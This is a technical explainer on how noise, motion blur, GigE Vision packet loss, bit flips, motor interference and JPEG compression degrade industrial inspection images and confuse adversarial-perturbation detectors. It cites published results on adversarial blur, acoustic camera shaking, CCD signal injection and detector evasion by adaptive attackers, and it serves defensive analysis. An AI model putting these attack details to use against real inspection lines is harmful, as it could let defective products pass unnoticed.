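Noise and blur together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. STFPM's score fell by 0.089 with medium noise, 0.046 with medium blur, and 0.217 with both. DFKDE did slightly better with both than with blur alone, so this isn't a general rule.

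These blurs are much longer than the two pixels of the example belt. The researchers also shrank their images to 112 × 112 pixels, and if they did so before adding the blur, even the low level smeared each point across an eighth of the picture. The mismatch between blurred training images and clean test images is more realistic, because a factory would create it by collecting training images on a shaking rig and then repairing the rig. Changes in blur disrupt an anomaly detector, and a sharper image can differ from its training images as much as a softer one.

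Other industrial studies mix blur with different faults. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 12 product categories after adding a mixture of artificial changes, including noise, blur, shadows and altered perspective. Mean AUROC dropped from 0.916 to 0.744 for PatchCore and from 0.907 to 0.486 for RD4AD, another detector. Some detectors also marked defects on good parts. In *RobustMAD*, Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested small models that answer written questions about inspection images. They blurred half the images and darkened the rest, and the small models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by only 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. On questions about defects in a single image, the loss reached 3.7 points.

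Blur hardly affects some defect-finding models. *A Multi-Parameter Inspection Platform for Transparent Packaging Containers* reports only minor changes on glass ampoules under simulated motion blur. In *Recognition, Localization and 3D Geometric Morphology Calculation of Microblind Holes*, a 20-pixel blur reduced precision by 2.3%. But precision is the share of reported finds that are real, so it can stay high while the model misses more targets. *A Robust Method for Extracting Anti-Loosening Lines for Turbine Unit Bolts* cautions that severe smear may erase a marking before the model receives the image.

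Published averages are therefore a poor guide to any particular line. Testing the line itself is a better guide, as in *Vision-Based Automated Inspection of Box Meals for Food Portion Defects*, which ran lunch boxes past the camera at seven conveyor speeds.

### Deliberate blur

An attacker can mislead a model with a deliberately chosen blur instead of a noise-like pattern, and the result may look like an ordinary photograph of something moving. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on everyday photographs. Choosing a separate blur for each pixel misled the target network on 89.2% of images, but the pictures looked unnatural. A single blur shared by the whole image looked more plausible and succeeded on 62.4%. Ordinary Gaussian blur, not tailored to the network, misled it on 34.7%.

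Making the blur physically plausible thus reduced the attack's success rate, but the attack still often worked. However, the settings allowed shifts of up to 40% of the image size. Smears close to that long would stand out on a production line that normally has two pixels of blur, and nobody appears to have tested how well the attack works within two pixels on industrial images.

Guo and colleagues also moved a simulated camera along the path they had calculated. The resulting blur misled the target network 85.3% of the time, but it misled three other networks at most 14.6% of the time. An attacker without a copy of the plant's model would probably succeed much less often than one with a copy.

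Sound can also shake a real camera. Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI a Headache*, fixed a webcam to a loudspeaker and pointed it at photographs on a monitor. At certain low frequencies, the share of the model's detections with at least 50% confidence fell by nearly 10%. The model missed some objects, mislabelled others and reported some that were not there. This setup is very different from a factory camera on a heavy frame, but the experiment shows that an attacker can cause blur without touching the image file.

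Blur added by software after capture may leave a trace in the sensor noise. Real motion blurs the light before the sensor counts the photons, so the noise still varies independently from pixel to pixel. Software that averages neighbouring pixels smooths the noise too. Averaging pairs of pixels would halve the example camera's noise variance, from 3.4 to about 1.7, while the edges would look the same as after real motion. Checking for reduced noise fails if the camera itself smooths its images, and an adaptive attacker could add noise to replace what was lost. The check also cannot detect an attacker who physically shakes the camera or lengthens its exposure.

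### Signs of real vibration

Real motion blur has to fit the geometry of the scene. If a camera shakes sideways in front of a flat, rigid part, every point should smear in the same direction and by the same length. Blur that varies from pixel to pixel would not fit this pattern. If only the part moves, it should smear while fixed brackets in the background stay sharp.

Motion does not always blur an image evenly. *Depth-Aware Image Compositing Model for Parallax Camera Motion Blur* (2023) analyses how blur from sideways camera movement varies with distance; a point 20% closer to the lens smears 25% further. *Decoding Motion-Blurred QR Codes* (2026) adds that rotation and changes of distance during the exposure make blur vary even across a flat code. An engineer should therefore compare the image with the blur expected from the machine's motion. *Deep Learning Based Steel Pipe Weld Defect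 Detection* (2021) predicts blur on rotating pipes, taking its direction from the edge of the weld and its length from the frame rate and rotation speed.

Motion blur should also be proportional to belt speed and exposure time, so halving either should halve the smear. Blur from vibration may grow and fade at regular intervals. Suppose a camera photographs ten parts a second while its mount vibrates at 50.1 Hz. Each photograph is taken a hundredth of a cycle later in the vibration than the one before, so the blur grows and fades once every 50 parts. At exactly 50 Hz, every photograph would be taken at the same point in the cycle and have the same blur.

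A worn bearing blurs images of good and defective parts alike while it shakes the camera. Blur that appears only on parts later found to be cracked is much more suspicious, because an attacker who wants bad parts to pass has no reason to blur the good ones. A single blurred image among sharp ones is weak evidence of tampering, since slow vibration produces these by chance. If the blur perfectly matches the machine's motion and accelerometer records support the match, this proves that something shook the camera, but someone may have shaken it deliberately.

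## Electrical interference, lost packets and compression

Transmission errors between camera and computer look different from noise or blur because they usually ruin part of the image and leave the rest untouched. Compression is the exception, since it changes nearly every pixel slightly, as a small attack does.

GigE Vision, a widely used standard for this link, carries images over ordinary Ethernet cable up to 100 metres long. It sends them by UDP, which does not guarantee that data will arrive or that it will arrive in order, as the trade association A3 explains in *Comprehensive System Integration Optimizes Data Reliability*.

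### How a frame travels

For *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, Peri and Wool (2024) recorded this traffic from an industrial camera in a test car. Each frame began with a leader packet containing the image's width, height and timestamp. Payload packets then carried the raw pixel values row by row, and a trailer packet marked the end of the frame.

Their camera produced images of 1936 × 1216 pixels at one byte per pixel, or about 2.35 million bytes. Each packet held 9,000 bytes, including a 50-byte header, which left room for 8,950 pixels, or about 4.6 rows. A frame needed about 263 payload packets. Every packet carries its own number and the number of its frame, so the computer can put the pixels in the right place even if packets arrive out of order.

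If the hundredth payload packet is lost, the gap starts at pixel 1,299 of row 458 and ends at pixel 568 of row 463. Any gap from a lost packet must start and end at packet boundaries, so a missing region with other edges must have another cause. A gap that does match packet boundaries could still be an attack, because an attacker who injects packets produces the same boundaries.

The gap left by a lost packet is black if the software clears the memory before each frame, but shows pixels from an earlier frame if the software reuses the memory without clearing it. On a line where every part sits in the same position, those old pixels may show a good part, and a small scratch inside the gap would then disappear without leaving an obvious stripe. Few accidental errors look more like sabotage, although the missing pixels would have to cover the scratch.

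Software also differs in what it does with an incomplete frame. According to its manual (2025), MVTec's *Image Source Plugin for GigE Vision compliant cameras* delivers such frames by default, although they can contain "stripe-like artifacts". It discards them only if the leader or trailer is missing, or if the user has changed the setting. Teledyne Vision Solutions' *Troubleshooting Image Consistency Errors* describes one viewer that discards torn images and another that displays them. A loose connector could therefore cause either missing or striped images, depending on the software.

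A late packet does no harm if it arrives before the frame times out. Neither does a repeated packet, which writes the same pixels to the same place. A repeated or missing frame is more dangerous, because the image looks perfect but may show the wrong part. According to Peri and Wool, the standard doesn't require the receiver to check that frame numbers increase, and one camera maker's default software didn't check them. Andy Long, who runs a company that builds inspection systems, told A3 that the real concern is how hard it can be to identify dropped frames. If the software matches images to parts by counting, it would assign every verdict after an unnoticed dropped frame to the wrong part.

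### Asking for a packet again

UDP doesn't guarantee delivery, so GigE Vision lets the computer request missing packets. Basler (2017) describes how its network driver does this. When packet 1003 arrives straight after packet 1001, the driver registers packet 1002 as missing and requests it from the camera. If the camera doesn't respond within a set time, the driver repeats the request, up to a maximum number of requests, and then counts the packet as lost. Packets missing from the end of a frame need a separate timer, because no later packet arrives to reveal the gap.

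MVTec points out that the camera no longer has the packet if a resend request is sent too late, and that requesting it too early produces duplicates. Resends also take up capacity, and Teledyne Vision Solutions cautions that they can delay the images that follow if the link is already nearly full.

Many packets are lost for reasons unrelated to the cable. The camera maker Baumer reports that Windows takes around 15 milliseconds to switch between two tasks, which can be long enough to fill the computer's packet queues. A gigabit link at its full 125 megabytes per second delivers about 208 packets in that time, or most of a frame. Overloaded switches, old network cards and wrong settings can also cause packet loss.

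MVTec's software counts lost packets, duplicates, resend requests and packets that the camera could no longer supply. In an ideal setup, lost packets and resend requests stay at zero. A striped image with no matching rise in the lost-packet count would be odd and worth investigating.

### How many frames are damaged

If each packet has an independent chance p of being lost for good, and a frame has n packets, the share of damaged frames is

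1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses 263 packets per frame and a line that takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour.

| Packets lost for good | Damaged frames | Damaged frames per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 8,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.6% | 930 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26% | 95 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.026% | 9.5 |

Resending each missing packet once can account for the difference between the top and bottom rows. If one packet in a thousand goes missing and one resend in a thousand also fails, only one packet in a million is lost for good. The line would still get nine or ten damaged images an hour, which is surely far more than the number of manipulated images on most production lines.

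Real losses often come in bursts, because a full queue drops many packets in a row. If packets disappear ten at a time and the average loss is still one in a thousand, fewer than 3% of frames are damaged, but each damaged frame typically loses about 46 rows. Resending also helps less during a burst, since whatever blocked the packet may still be blocking its replacement.

Losses can even depend on what is in the picture. *Linux igb Driver Causing Consecutive Resends with Jumbo Frames and PTP*, from the camera maker JAI, describes a bug in a Linux network driver. On certain Intel network adapters, with large packets and hardware timestamps switched on, the driver cut short some packets that consisted mostly of zeros. Very dark images contain many such packets, so covering the lens could trigger the fault. A technician taking dark frames to look for hot pixels might therefore see corrupted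 images that never appear in normal production. Damage that affects only some kinds of image can thus have an innocent cause, even though it looks suspicious.

### Flipped bits

An 8-bit pixel value is a sum of powers of two, from 1 for the lowest bit to 128 for the highest. Flipping the lowest bit changes the brightness by one step, which is less than the typical noise of the example camera. Flipping the highest bit changes it by 128 steps, enough to brighten a dark grey pixel from 40 to 168. If all eight bits are equally likely to flip, half of the flips exceed the eight steps that a perturbation budget of 8/255 allows.

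A flipped high bit leaves a single bright or dark dot, like a hot pixel except that it moves from frame to frame. An adversarial perturbation usually changes many pixels slightly. In the linear model with 10,000 weights of +1 or −1, a flipped high bit shifts the score by 128, while an attack that changes each pixel by two steps shifts it by 20,000. The dot has more effect on a model that detects small specks.

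On Ethernet, a flipped bit rarely reaches the image, because the network card checks every packet and discards damaged ones. One wrong bit can lose 8,950 pixels unless a resend succeeds. A 9,000-byte packet has 72,000 bits, so an error rate of one bit in 72 million loses one packet in a thousand. Without the check, the same error rate would leave about one wrong pixel in every four frames.

### What error checks catch

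The simplest check is a checksum. The sender adds up the data and attaches the total, and the receiver adds up what arrived and compares the two totals. UDP's checksum adds the data in 16-bit pieces, so the total stays the same if two pieces swap places, or if one rises by 128 and another falls by 128. Shannigrahi and Partridge, in *Big Data, Transmission Errors, and the Internet*, add that this checksum misses inserted or deleted 16-bit zeros and is optional in UDP.

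Engineers compare checks by their Hamming distance, which *Large-Block Modular Addition Checksum Algorithms* (2023) defines as the smallest number of flipped bits that can go undetected. A check with a Hamming distance of 2 catches every single-bit error but misses at least one combination of two flipped bits. The checksums in that paper have a distance of 2 or 3.

Ethernet uses a stronger check called a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC. The sender treats the packet as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor using arithmetic without carrying, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division. An error goes undetected only if the pattern of flipped bits is a multiple of the divisor. A burst of errors shorter than the divisor cannot be a multiple of it, so the CRC always catches short bursts, such as those a brief electrical spike might cause.

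According to Shannigrahi and Partridge, well-chosen 32-bit CRCs have a Hamming distance of 4 for any useful packet size, so they detect every error of up to three flipped bits. They miss about one in 2³² (4.3 billion) other random errors. If the example line sends ten frames a second and interference scrambles one packet in a thousand, the CRC would miss a damaged packet about once in 50 years.

Damage is more likely to go undetected where the CRC doesn't cover the data. *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* (Jones, 2015) describes a failure at Twitter in which a network switch appears to have corrupted packets, though a software bug also contributed. Switches recalculate the Ethernet CRC before passing a packet on, so a packet damaged inside the switch can leave with a CRC that matches the damaged data. Shannigrahi and Partridge cite further evidence of undetected errors from a study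 of a research network, in which 1 in 121 large file transfers delivered a file whose checksum didn't match the original's. A short cable between camera and computer leaves fewer places for this to happen, but the CRC still wouldn't detect damage in the camera's memory before it is calculated or in the computer's memory after it is checked.

None of these checks protects against an attacker who recomputes them. The method is public and uses no secret, so anyone who changes the pixels can calculate a matching CRC, and an ordinary network card does this automatically. Partridge's mailing-list post *how better protocols could solve those problems better* recommends an error check for transmission and a separate security check at a higher level. The security check has to assume an adversary, so it needs cryptographic authentication. A valid CRC is good evidence against damage on the cable but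 no evidence against manipulation. A failed CRC points towards a fault, because a competent attacker would have corrected it.

### Links with stronger and weaker checks

Camera Link, an older interface, has no error correction or resend, according to Teledyne Vision Solutions' *Interfaces for Machine Vision*. Flipped bits on such a link can appear in the image as wrong pixels. Its successor, Camera Link HS, detects errors with a 32-bit CRC and can resend data, and Quality Magazine's *Meet the Machine Vision Standards* notes that the hardware handles both. Electronic Design's *Machine Vision Focuses on Standards and Integration* mentions two-of-three voting, in which the receiver accepts a value if it is the same in at least two of three copies.

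GigE Vision is somewhere between the two, but its reliability varies. A camera can comply with the standard without offering packet recovery, although most high-end industrial cameras have it. Eric Bourbonnais, who chairs the standard's technical committee, explains in Vision Systems Design's *How GigE Vision 3.0 Fits in the Machine Vision Ecosystem* that the standard defines ways to make transmission reliable but sets no performance requirements.

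The committee approved version 3.0 on 17 April 2026, according to A3's *GigE Vision*. The new version adds RoCEv2, a way of streaming images that writes data directly into the computer's memory. Bourbonnais says network cards with RoCEv2 detect and correct errors themselves, which leaves less work for the computer's processor. The standard still includes the UDP method, so factories with older cameras gain nothing until they replace them. RoCEv2 should reduce transfer errors, but error correction alone won't stop anyone from altering an image.

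### Motors, drives and deliberate interference

Motors and the electronic drives that control their speed are commonly suspected causes of camera faults. A drive switches voltage on and off thousands of times a second, and each sharp change can induce a small voltage in a nearby cable. Ethernet reduces the effect of this interference by sending opposite signals along a twisted pair of wires. Both wires pick up nearly the same interference, and the receiver removes most of it by subtracting one signal from the other. A damaged shield, a poor connector or a long run beside a motor cable weakens this protection.

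Interference on the digital link flips bits, so on Ethernet it mostly causes lost packets. Interference inside the camera, before digitisation, changes the pixel values themselves. Suppose a sensor reads one row every 10 microseconds and picks up interference from a drive that switches 8,000 times a second. One switching cycle lasts 12.5 rows, so faint horizontal bands appear 12 or 13 rows apart. Like other errors shared across a row, these bands affect the inspection model more than independent noise of the same size. The CRCs will still be valid, because the camera calculates them after the interference has changed the pixel values.

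Published measurements of how often motor drives damage inspection images seem to be lacking, and drives are easy to blame too quickly. Robert Eastlund, another builder of inspection systems, told A3 about a customer in northern Alaska whose images were sometimes missing 10% of their data. He briefly considered electromagnetic interference but thought the cabling was a more likely cause. Losses that start and stop with a particular motor would be much better evidence of interference than missing data alone.

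Someone can also cause interference deliberately. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (Köhler, Baker and Martinovic, 2021) showed that electromagnetic signals can alter an image before the camera digitises it. A CCD sensor moves the charge from all its pixels through shared circuits to a single measuring unit. An outside signal can add charge in these circuits, and the unit measures it the same way as charge produced by light.

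They tested the effect on barcode reading with an industrial camera. With enough exposure or gain, the camera normally found the barcodes in over 99% of frames. In one such setting, interference cut this to 1%, although a person could barely see the difference in the image. Longer exposures made the attack less effective.

The experiment tested only two CCD cameras, at distances of up to 50 centimetres, and the signal did not affect two cameras with CMOS sensors, which measure the charge at each pixel. The signal could only brighten pixels, and the researchers couldn't control where in the frame the pattern appeared. Stopping a barcode reader is easier than making an inspection model accept a particular cracked part. However, CCD sensors remain in use in industrial automation, and neither a CRC nor encryption of the link would detect the attack. Köhler and colleagues suggest occasionally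 taking a frame at the shortest possible exposure, when the sensor should record almost no light. Any strong signal in that frame probably came from interference, though the test can't distinguish deliberate interference from accidental interference.

### How JPEG changes an image

The frames that Peri and Wool recorded were uncompressed, but GigE Vision has allowed JPEG images since version 2.0. Factories may also use JPEG to save space when they archive images or collect them for training. JPEG discards detail that people hardly notice, in four steps:

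1. The software divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels.
2. A frequency transform rewrites the 64 pixel values in each block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard.
3. The software divides each coefficient F by a step size q and rounds the result to a whole number. Fine patterns usually get larger steps.
4. To display the image, the software multiplies the whole numbers by their step sizes and reverses the transform.

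The third step causes nearly all of the loss. The coefficient that comes back is

F′ = q · round(F / q)

With a step size of 40, a coefficient of 15 becomes 0, which removes its pattern from the block, while a coefficient of 25 becomes 40, which strengthens its pattern. In the standard transform, an error in one coefficient changes any one pixel by at most a quarter as much, so each of these errors of 15 changes a pixel by at most 3.75 brightness steps. That is well within a perturbation budget of 8/255, although errors from several coefficients can add up to more.

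JPEG compression errors resemble a small attack. They change many pixels by a few intensity levels each, often in fine patterns that are hard to see. Each rounding error affects a whole block of pixels, so the pixel errors are related to one another, unlike sensor noise. The errors also depend on the image, and compressing the same original with the same settings reproduces them. A manipulation detector tuned on uncompressed images may therefore flag a harmless JPEG.

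Unlike an attack, JPEG errors aren't designed to change the inspection model's score, so most of their effect on it should cancel out. They can still do serious damage, as they did to Ford and colleagues' noisy photographs.

Compression also makes each transfer error more damaging. A flipped bit in a raw image changes one pixel, but in a JPEG file it can make the software misread everything up to the next restart marker, or to the end of the image data if there is none. This happens because JPEG codes vary in length and follow one another without gaps. If compression shrinks the example frame to a tenth of its size, the frame needs only about 26 packets. At a loss of one packet in a thousand, about 2.6% of frames lose data instead of 23%, but a single lost packet can ruin a much larger part of the image.

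JPEG compression leaves traces that help identify it. Faint edges may appear every eight pixels, and the coefficients of a newly decompressed image lie close to multiples of their quantization step sizes. A perturbation added afterwards would move them away from those multiples, but so would resizing the image or adjusting its brightness. An attacker could also hide the change by saving the altered image as a JPEG again, though this might round away part of the perturbation.

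## Manipulation detectors and how they react to degraded images

Most manipulation detectors give an image a single score and flag the image if the score is above a threshold. The designer usually sets the threshold on clean images, for example at the value that 5% of them exceed. If the designer includes no degraded images in this step, the designer won't know how many of them the detector will flag.

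How a manipulation detector reacts to a degraded image depends on what its score measures. Some detectors measure fine detail in the pixels, others measure how far the model's output moves when the image changes slightly, and others measure how far the image's internal features lie from those of normal images. Ordinary sensor or transmission faults can cause errors in all three types, but each type is vulnerable to different faults.

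### Fine detail in the pixels

A standard adversarial perturbation moves neighbouring pixels up and down with little regard to one another, so it adds fine detail everywhere, even on smooth surfaces. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, measures this detail with the score

T = (Gu)ᵀP(Gu) / Σx²

x stands for the pixel values, and u is the same image with a border of repeated pixels. G measures how much the brightness changes from each pixel to the next, and P is a set of weights. In plain terms, T is the total squared change between neighbouring pixels, divided by the total squared brightness. Calculating T requires no training and no access to the inspection model.

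Corbino tested it on one photograph of peppers, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The one-step gradient attack made a network label the peppers as a doormat and raised T to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, depending on the version of G. PGD made the network label them as a maraca and raised T to about twice its clean value. A smooth wave pattern of the same amplitude changed T by only 1%.

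The wave pattern is a useful control for amplitude but not for sensor noise, which is also fine detail. If each pixel has an independent error with variance v, the difference between two neighbours has variance 2v. Each pixel has one neighbour to the right and one below, so the errors add 4v per pixel to the numerator. An attack that raises or lowers every pixel value by two steps, with unrelated signs, has a v of 4 and adds 16. Switching the example camera to its short exposure and high gain raises the noise variance by 10.7 and adds about 43, so the new setting looks like a stronger attack than the real one.

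A lost packet can have the same effect. In the 1936 × 1216 frame described earlier, a black gap across a smooth surface of brightness 100 has an upper and a lower edge, each 1,936 pixels long. Together the edges add 2 × 1,936 × 100², or about 39 million, to the total. The two-step attack adds 16 for each of the frame's 2.35 million pixels, or about 38 million. These totals are too close to distinguish the two cases, but a map of where the detail lies would.

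Blur causes the opposite error. It removes fine detail and lowers T, so an attacked image from a shaking camera could score below a clean, sharp one.

The budget in Corbino's test was also eight times the 2/255 that was enough to defeat PatchCore. The added detail grows with the square of the budget, so the same patterns at 2/255 would add only a 64th as much. T would then rise by an estimated 5% or so for the one-step attack and less than 2% for PGD. A threshold tight enough to catch such small rises might work on a line where every part looks alike and sits in the same place, but only while the lighting, gain and sensor temperature stay constant. Corbino also accepts that an adaptive attacker could bring T close to its clean value, though the attack would then succeed less often or need a larger budget.

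### How far the model's output moves

Other detectors alter the image slightly and run the inspection model again. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, use random noise n and calculate

Δ = |h₁(x) − h₁(x + n)| + |h₂(x) − h₂(x + n)| + …

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gives to each class. If noise changes a verdict from 90% good and 10% defective to 30% good and 70% defective, Δ is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Feature squeezing, an older method that they describe, works the same way but uses filters in place of noise. It smooths the image or reduces the number of brightness levels, and takes the largest change that any of the filters causes.

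Random noise rarely changes how a classifier labels an ordinary image, but it changes the label of an attacked image more easily. An attack usually moves the image only just past the decision boundary, into a small region where the classifier is wrong, and almost any further disturbance can move it out of that region.

This works well against attackers who don't expect it. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, feature squeezing detected 74% of attacks on ImageNet photographs. When Yu and colleagues let the attacker optimise against it, the detection rate fell below 1%, even at a false-alarm rate of 20%. The attacker pushes the image further past the decision boundary, where noise no longer changes its classification.

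They therefore added a second test, which counts the gradient steps needed to change an image's predicted class. An ordinary image needs few steps because some wrong class is always nearby, while an image pushed deep into the wrong class needs many. Together, the two tests detected at least 49% of attacks by a fully informed attacker, again with 20% false alarms. Checking one ordinary image took about five seconds, ten times the interval between image captures on the vial line.

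Any image with an unstable verdict can trigger a detector of this kind. An image of a borderline part can do so, and a noisy or blurred image of a normal part may too. Yu and colleagues caution that the method suits only models that tolerate random noise. Their ImageNet network tolerated noise with a standard deviation of about 25 brightness steps, but their CIFAR-10 network tolerated only about 2.6. At its short exposure, the example camera's noise exceeds 2.6 steps even before the detector adds more.

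In inspection, a filter can erase the defect that the model is meant to detect. A 3 × 3 median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine pixels around it. If a vertical scratch is one pixel wide, it fills three of those nine pixels, so the filter replaces it with the brightness of the surrounding surface. A model that had correctly classified the part as defective may now classify it as good, and the detector would report a real scratch as an attack. The filter also erases hot pixels and flipped bits, which could cause false alarms with a model that detects specks.

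### Falcon and its tailored noise

Falcon, which Shen, Bi and colleagues, in *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, chooses its noise separately for each image. One network compresses the image and a second reconstructs it. Falcon uses the difference between the image and its reconstruction as the noise pattern n, on the theory that this difference avoids the parts of a clean image that matter and picks out the perturbation in an attacked one. A third network chooses the strength s. The inspection model then classifies both x and x + sn, and the score is

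score = Flag + (1 − Cos)

Flag is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Cos is the cosine similarity between the two lists of confidence values, which is 1 if both lists have the same proportions. If the confidence in "good" drops from 90% to 80%, the score is about 0.01. If it drops from 60% to 30%, the label changes and the score is about 1.16.

Falcon's detection rate depends heavily on tailoring the noise. On ImageNet, with the false alarm rate fixed at 5%, Falcon detected 90% of one type of attack and 94% of another using tailored noise, but only 51% and 48% using ordinary Gaussian noise.

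Shen and colleagues also tested Falcon on six commercial image-recognition services, including those of Amazon, Google and Baidu. Falcon needs only two queries per image and the labels and confidence values that such services return. The researchers summarise the result as a detection rate of about 80% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, with individual detection rates ranging from 78% to 96%. This test used 100 clean photographs, so the false-alarm rate corresponds to five images. The detection rate stayed above 50% against attackers with full knowledge of Falcon.

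All these false-alarm rates come from clean images. Falcon's design gives a reason to expect more false alarms on noisy ones. The third network learns to choose the strength s that minimises

1/s + 0.1 × s‖n‖

where ‖n‖ is the total length of the noise pattern. The minimum lies at s = √(10/‖n‖), which makes the total disturbance s‖n‖ equal to √(10‖n‖). If heavier sensor noise doubles ‖n‖, Falcon disturbs the image about 1.4 times as much. A network won't hit this minimum exactly, and a stronger disturbance need not change the verdict, but the effect is easy to test and Shen and colleagues do not report doing so.

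After training on ImageNet photographs, Falcon detected 94% of attacks on that dataset but only 34% of attacks on portraits. After training on portraits, it detected between 7% and 16% of attacks on the three other datasets. A factory would therefore have to train it on images of its own parts, which is practical because the training uses only clean images.

### Distance from normal features

A deep network turns an image into a list of internal values, called features, before it reaches a verdict. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) is the usual starting point for detectors that check whether those features look normal. It uses the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

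D² = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

where f(x) is the list of features, μ is its average over normal images of one class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features are independent, D² is the sum of their squared distances from average, each measured in standard deviations. A feature that is 3 units off adds 9 if its standard deviation is 1, but only 0.09 if its standard deviation is 10. With several classes, the detector uses the distance to the nearest one.

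Manipulation detectors are based on the idea that an attack produces combinations of features that never occur in natural images. An unfamiliar degradation can also produce such combinations. If the normal images all came from a sharp camera in good light, then blur, compression or a new lamp may move the features as far as an attack does.

PatchCore finds defects by measuring how far an image's features are from those of good parts, so a manipulation detector built on the same measure would report cracks as attacks. Adding a class for defective parts helps only with the kinds of defect the factory already has examples of.

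An older approach trains a network to learn the difference. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues attached a small detector network to a classifier, usually at a middle layer, and trained it on ordinary images and an attacked copy of each. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations too small for people to see, the detector labelled more than 80% of images correctly for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. An attacker who knew the detector could reduce its accuracy almost to chance, but training the detector against such attackers brought it back above 70%.

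That training set contained only untouched and attacked images, so any added fine detail would have been enough to tell them apart. Training did not require the network to learn how a perturbation differs from sensor noise. The obvious remedy is to add noisy images as a separate class, but few later detectors were trained this way.

### A test on compressed face images

The fullest test of this confusion uses face images. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes work for ImageCLEF 2026, a public competition on deepfakes, which are generated or manipulated images of people. The attacked models judge whether a face is real or fake, so they correspond to the inspection model. The main set of attacked images consisted of 1,002 generated faces, altered within a budget of 2/255 so that these models would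 accept them as real.

The initial detector cropped each image in three ways, ran the crops through eight models and recorded how much each model's output changed, which gave 24 numbers per image. The best single number separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.761. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.981 using all 24 and flagged fewer than 0.5% of the clean generated faces.

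Kim and colleagues then ran it on the competition's 24,404 test images. The organisers had not released the JPEG quality settings, so the team estimated them from the strength of the block edges. These settings range from 1 to 100, and a lower setting rounds the image's coefficients more coarsely.

| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% |
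| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

The false-alarm rate over all 6,002 images in the table is 27%, but that average depends mostly on how many heavily compressed images the set contained. Even the best-quality images produced more than 13 times as many false alarms as the pilot had. If a factory archives its images as low-quality JPEGs and later investigates an incident using a detector tuned on raw frames, most of the archive could look manipulated.

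To find the cause, Kim and colleagues degraded 20 real images in various ways and used cosine similarity to compare the resulting 24 numbers with the pattern typical of attacks.

| Degradation | Similarity to the attack pattern |
|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.964 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 0.952 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.921 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.02 | 0.890 |
| Rotation by 20° | 0.826 |
| Gaussian blur, 3 × 3 pixels | 0.765 |
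| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.05 | 0.682 |
| Gaussian blur, 5 × 5 pixels | 0.674 |
| Poisson noise | 0.642 |

They conclude that cosine similarity cannot distinguish compression from an attack, and that noise and blur are less similar to one. For mild noise, the gap is small. A σ of 0.02 is about five brightness steps, not far above the example camera's noise at short exposure, and its similarity of 0.890 is closer to that of JPEG at quality 50 than to that of stronger noise. Cosine similarity also ignores how far the outputs move. Mild noise might move them in the same proportions as an attack but by much less, and the random forest might then not flag it. The comparison used only twenty images, which is too few to settle the matter.

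### Feature distance on the same faces

Kim and colleagues next tried Mahalanobis distance, hoping that compressed faces would still have normal features. They applied it to the last feature layer before classification in two models. On one, the AUROC for attacked images against all others was 0.515, barely better than guessing. Against real images compressed at quality 60, it was 0.022, meaning that the harmless compressed image scored as more suspicious than the attacked one in about 98% of comparisons. On the other model, the AUROC for this second comparison was 0.010.

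One likely reason is that the attack was designed to make a generated face pass for a real one. If it succeeds, the features computed just before the detector classifies the image should resemble those of a real face, so the distance is small. JPEG errors are not designed to keep the features normal. Reversing the score would not help, because the detector would then flag the clean images with the most normal features.

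They then measured the distance at five depths in the network and combined the results. Some depths still failed to separate attacks from compression, with an AUROC of 0.193 at one of them, but the combination reached an AUROC of 1.000 against real faces, clean generated faces and compressed faces, with 100 images in each group.

On the full test set, the detector missed all 1,002 images that Kim and colleagues had attacked themselves, and none of five attempted fixes raised the detection rate above 4.4%. Before this test, they had recalculated the averages and covariances from the pilot and test images together. The typical distance rose from 224 to 1,514, but the rule for combining distances still came from the pilot, so its threshold was no longer meaningful.

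They attribute the rise to greater variety in the full set. That can't be the whole explanation, since a wider covariance makes the distance to a given image smaller. The pilot's small size probably contributed, because a network of this kind represents an image with about a thousand features, and 100 images per group are far too few to estimate how those features vary together. The result is therefore stronger evidence against small pilots and unmatched thresholds than against measuring distance at several depths. A factory could make the same mistake by updating its reference images after a product change and keeping the old threshold.

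### The median filter after compression

The last method needed no reference images. Kim and colleagues applied a 3 × 3 median filter and measured

|f(filtered x) − f(x)|

where f is the model's raw output before conversion to a probability. Using the raw output made a large difference. In one model, filtering moved it by 31 units on average for attacked images and by 0.85 for real ones. Probabilities concealed this, because once a probability is almost exactly 0 or 1, even a large change in the raw output hardly moves it.

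Of the six models tested, all built on the same base network, EFFORT was clearly the best at detecting attacks, for reasons that remain unknown. The table gives its AUROC for four sources of attacked images.

| Images attacked | Uncompressed | After JPEG at quality 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Their 1,002 generated faces | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Other AI-generated images | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Face swaps | 0.89 | 0.68 |
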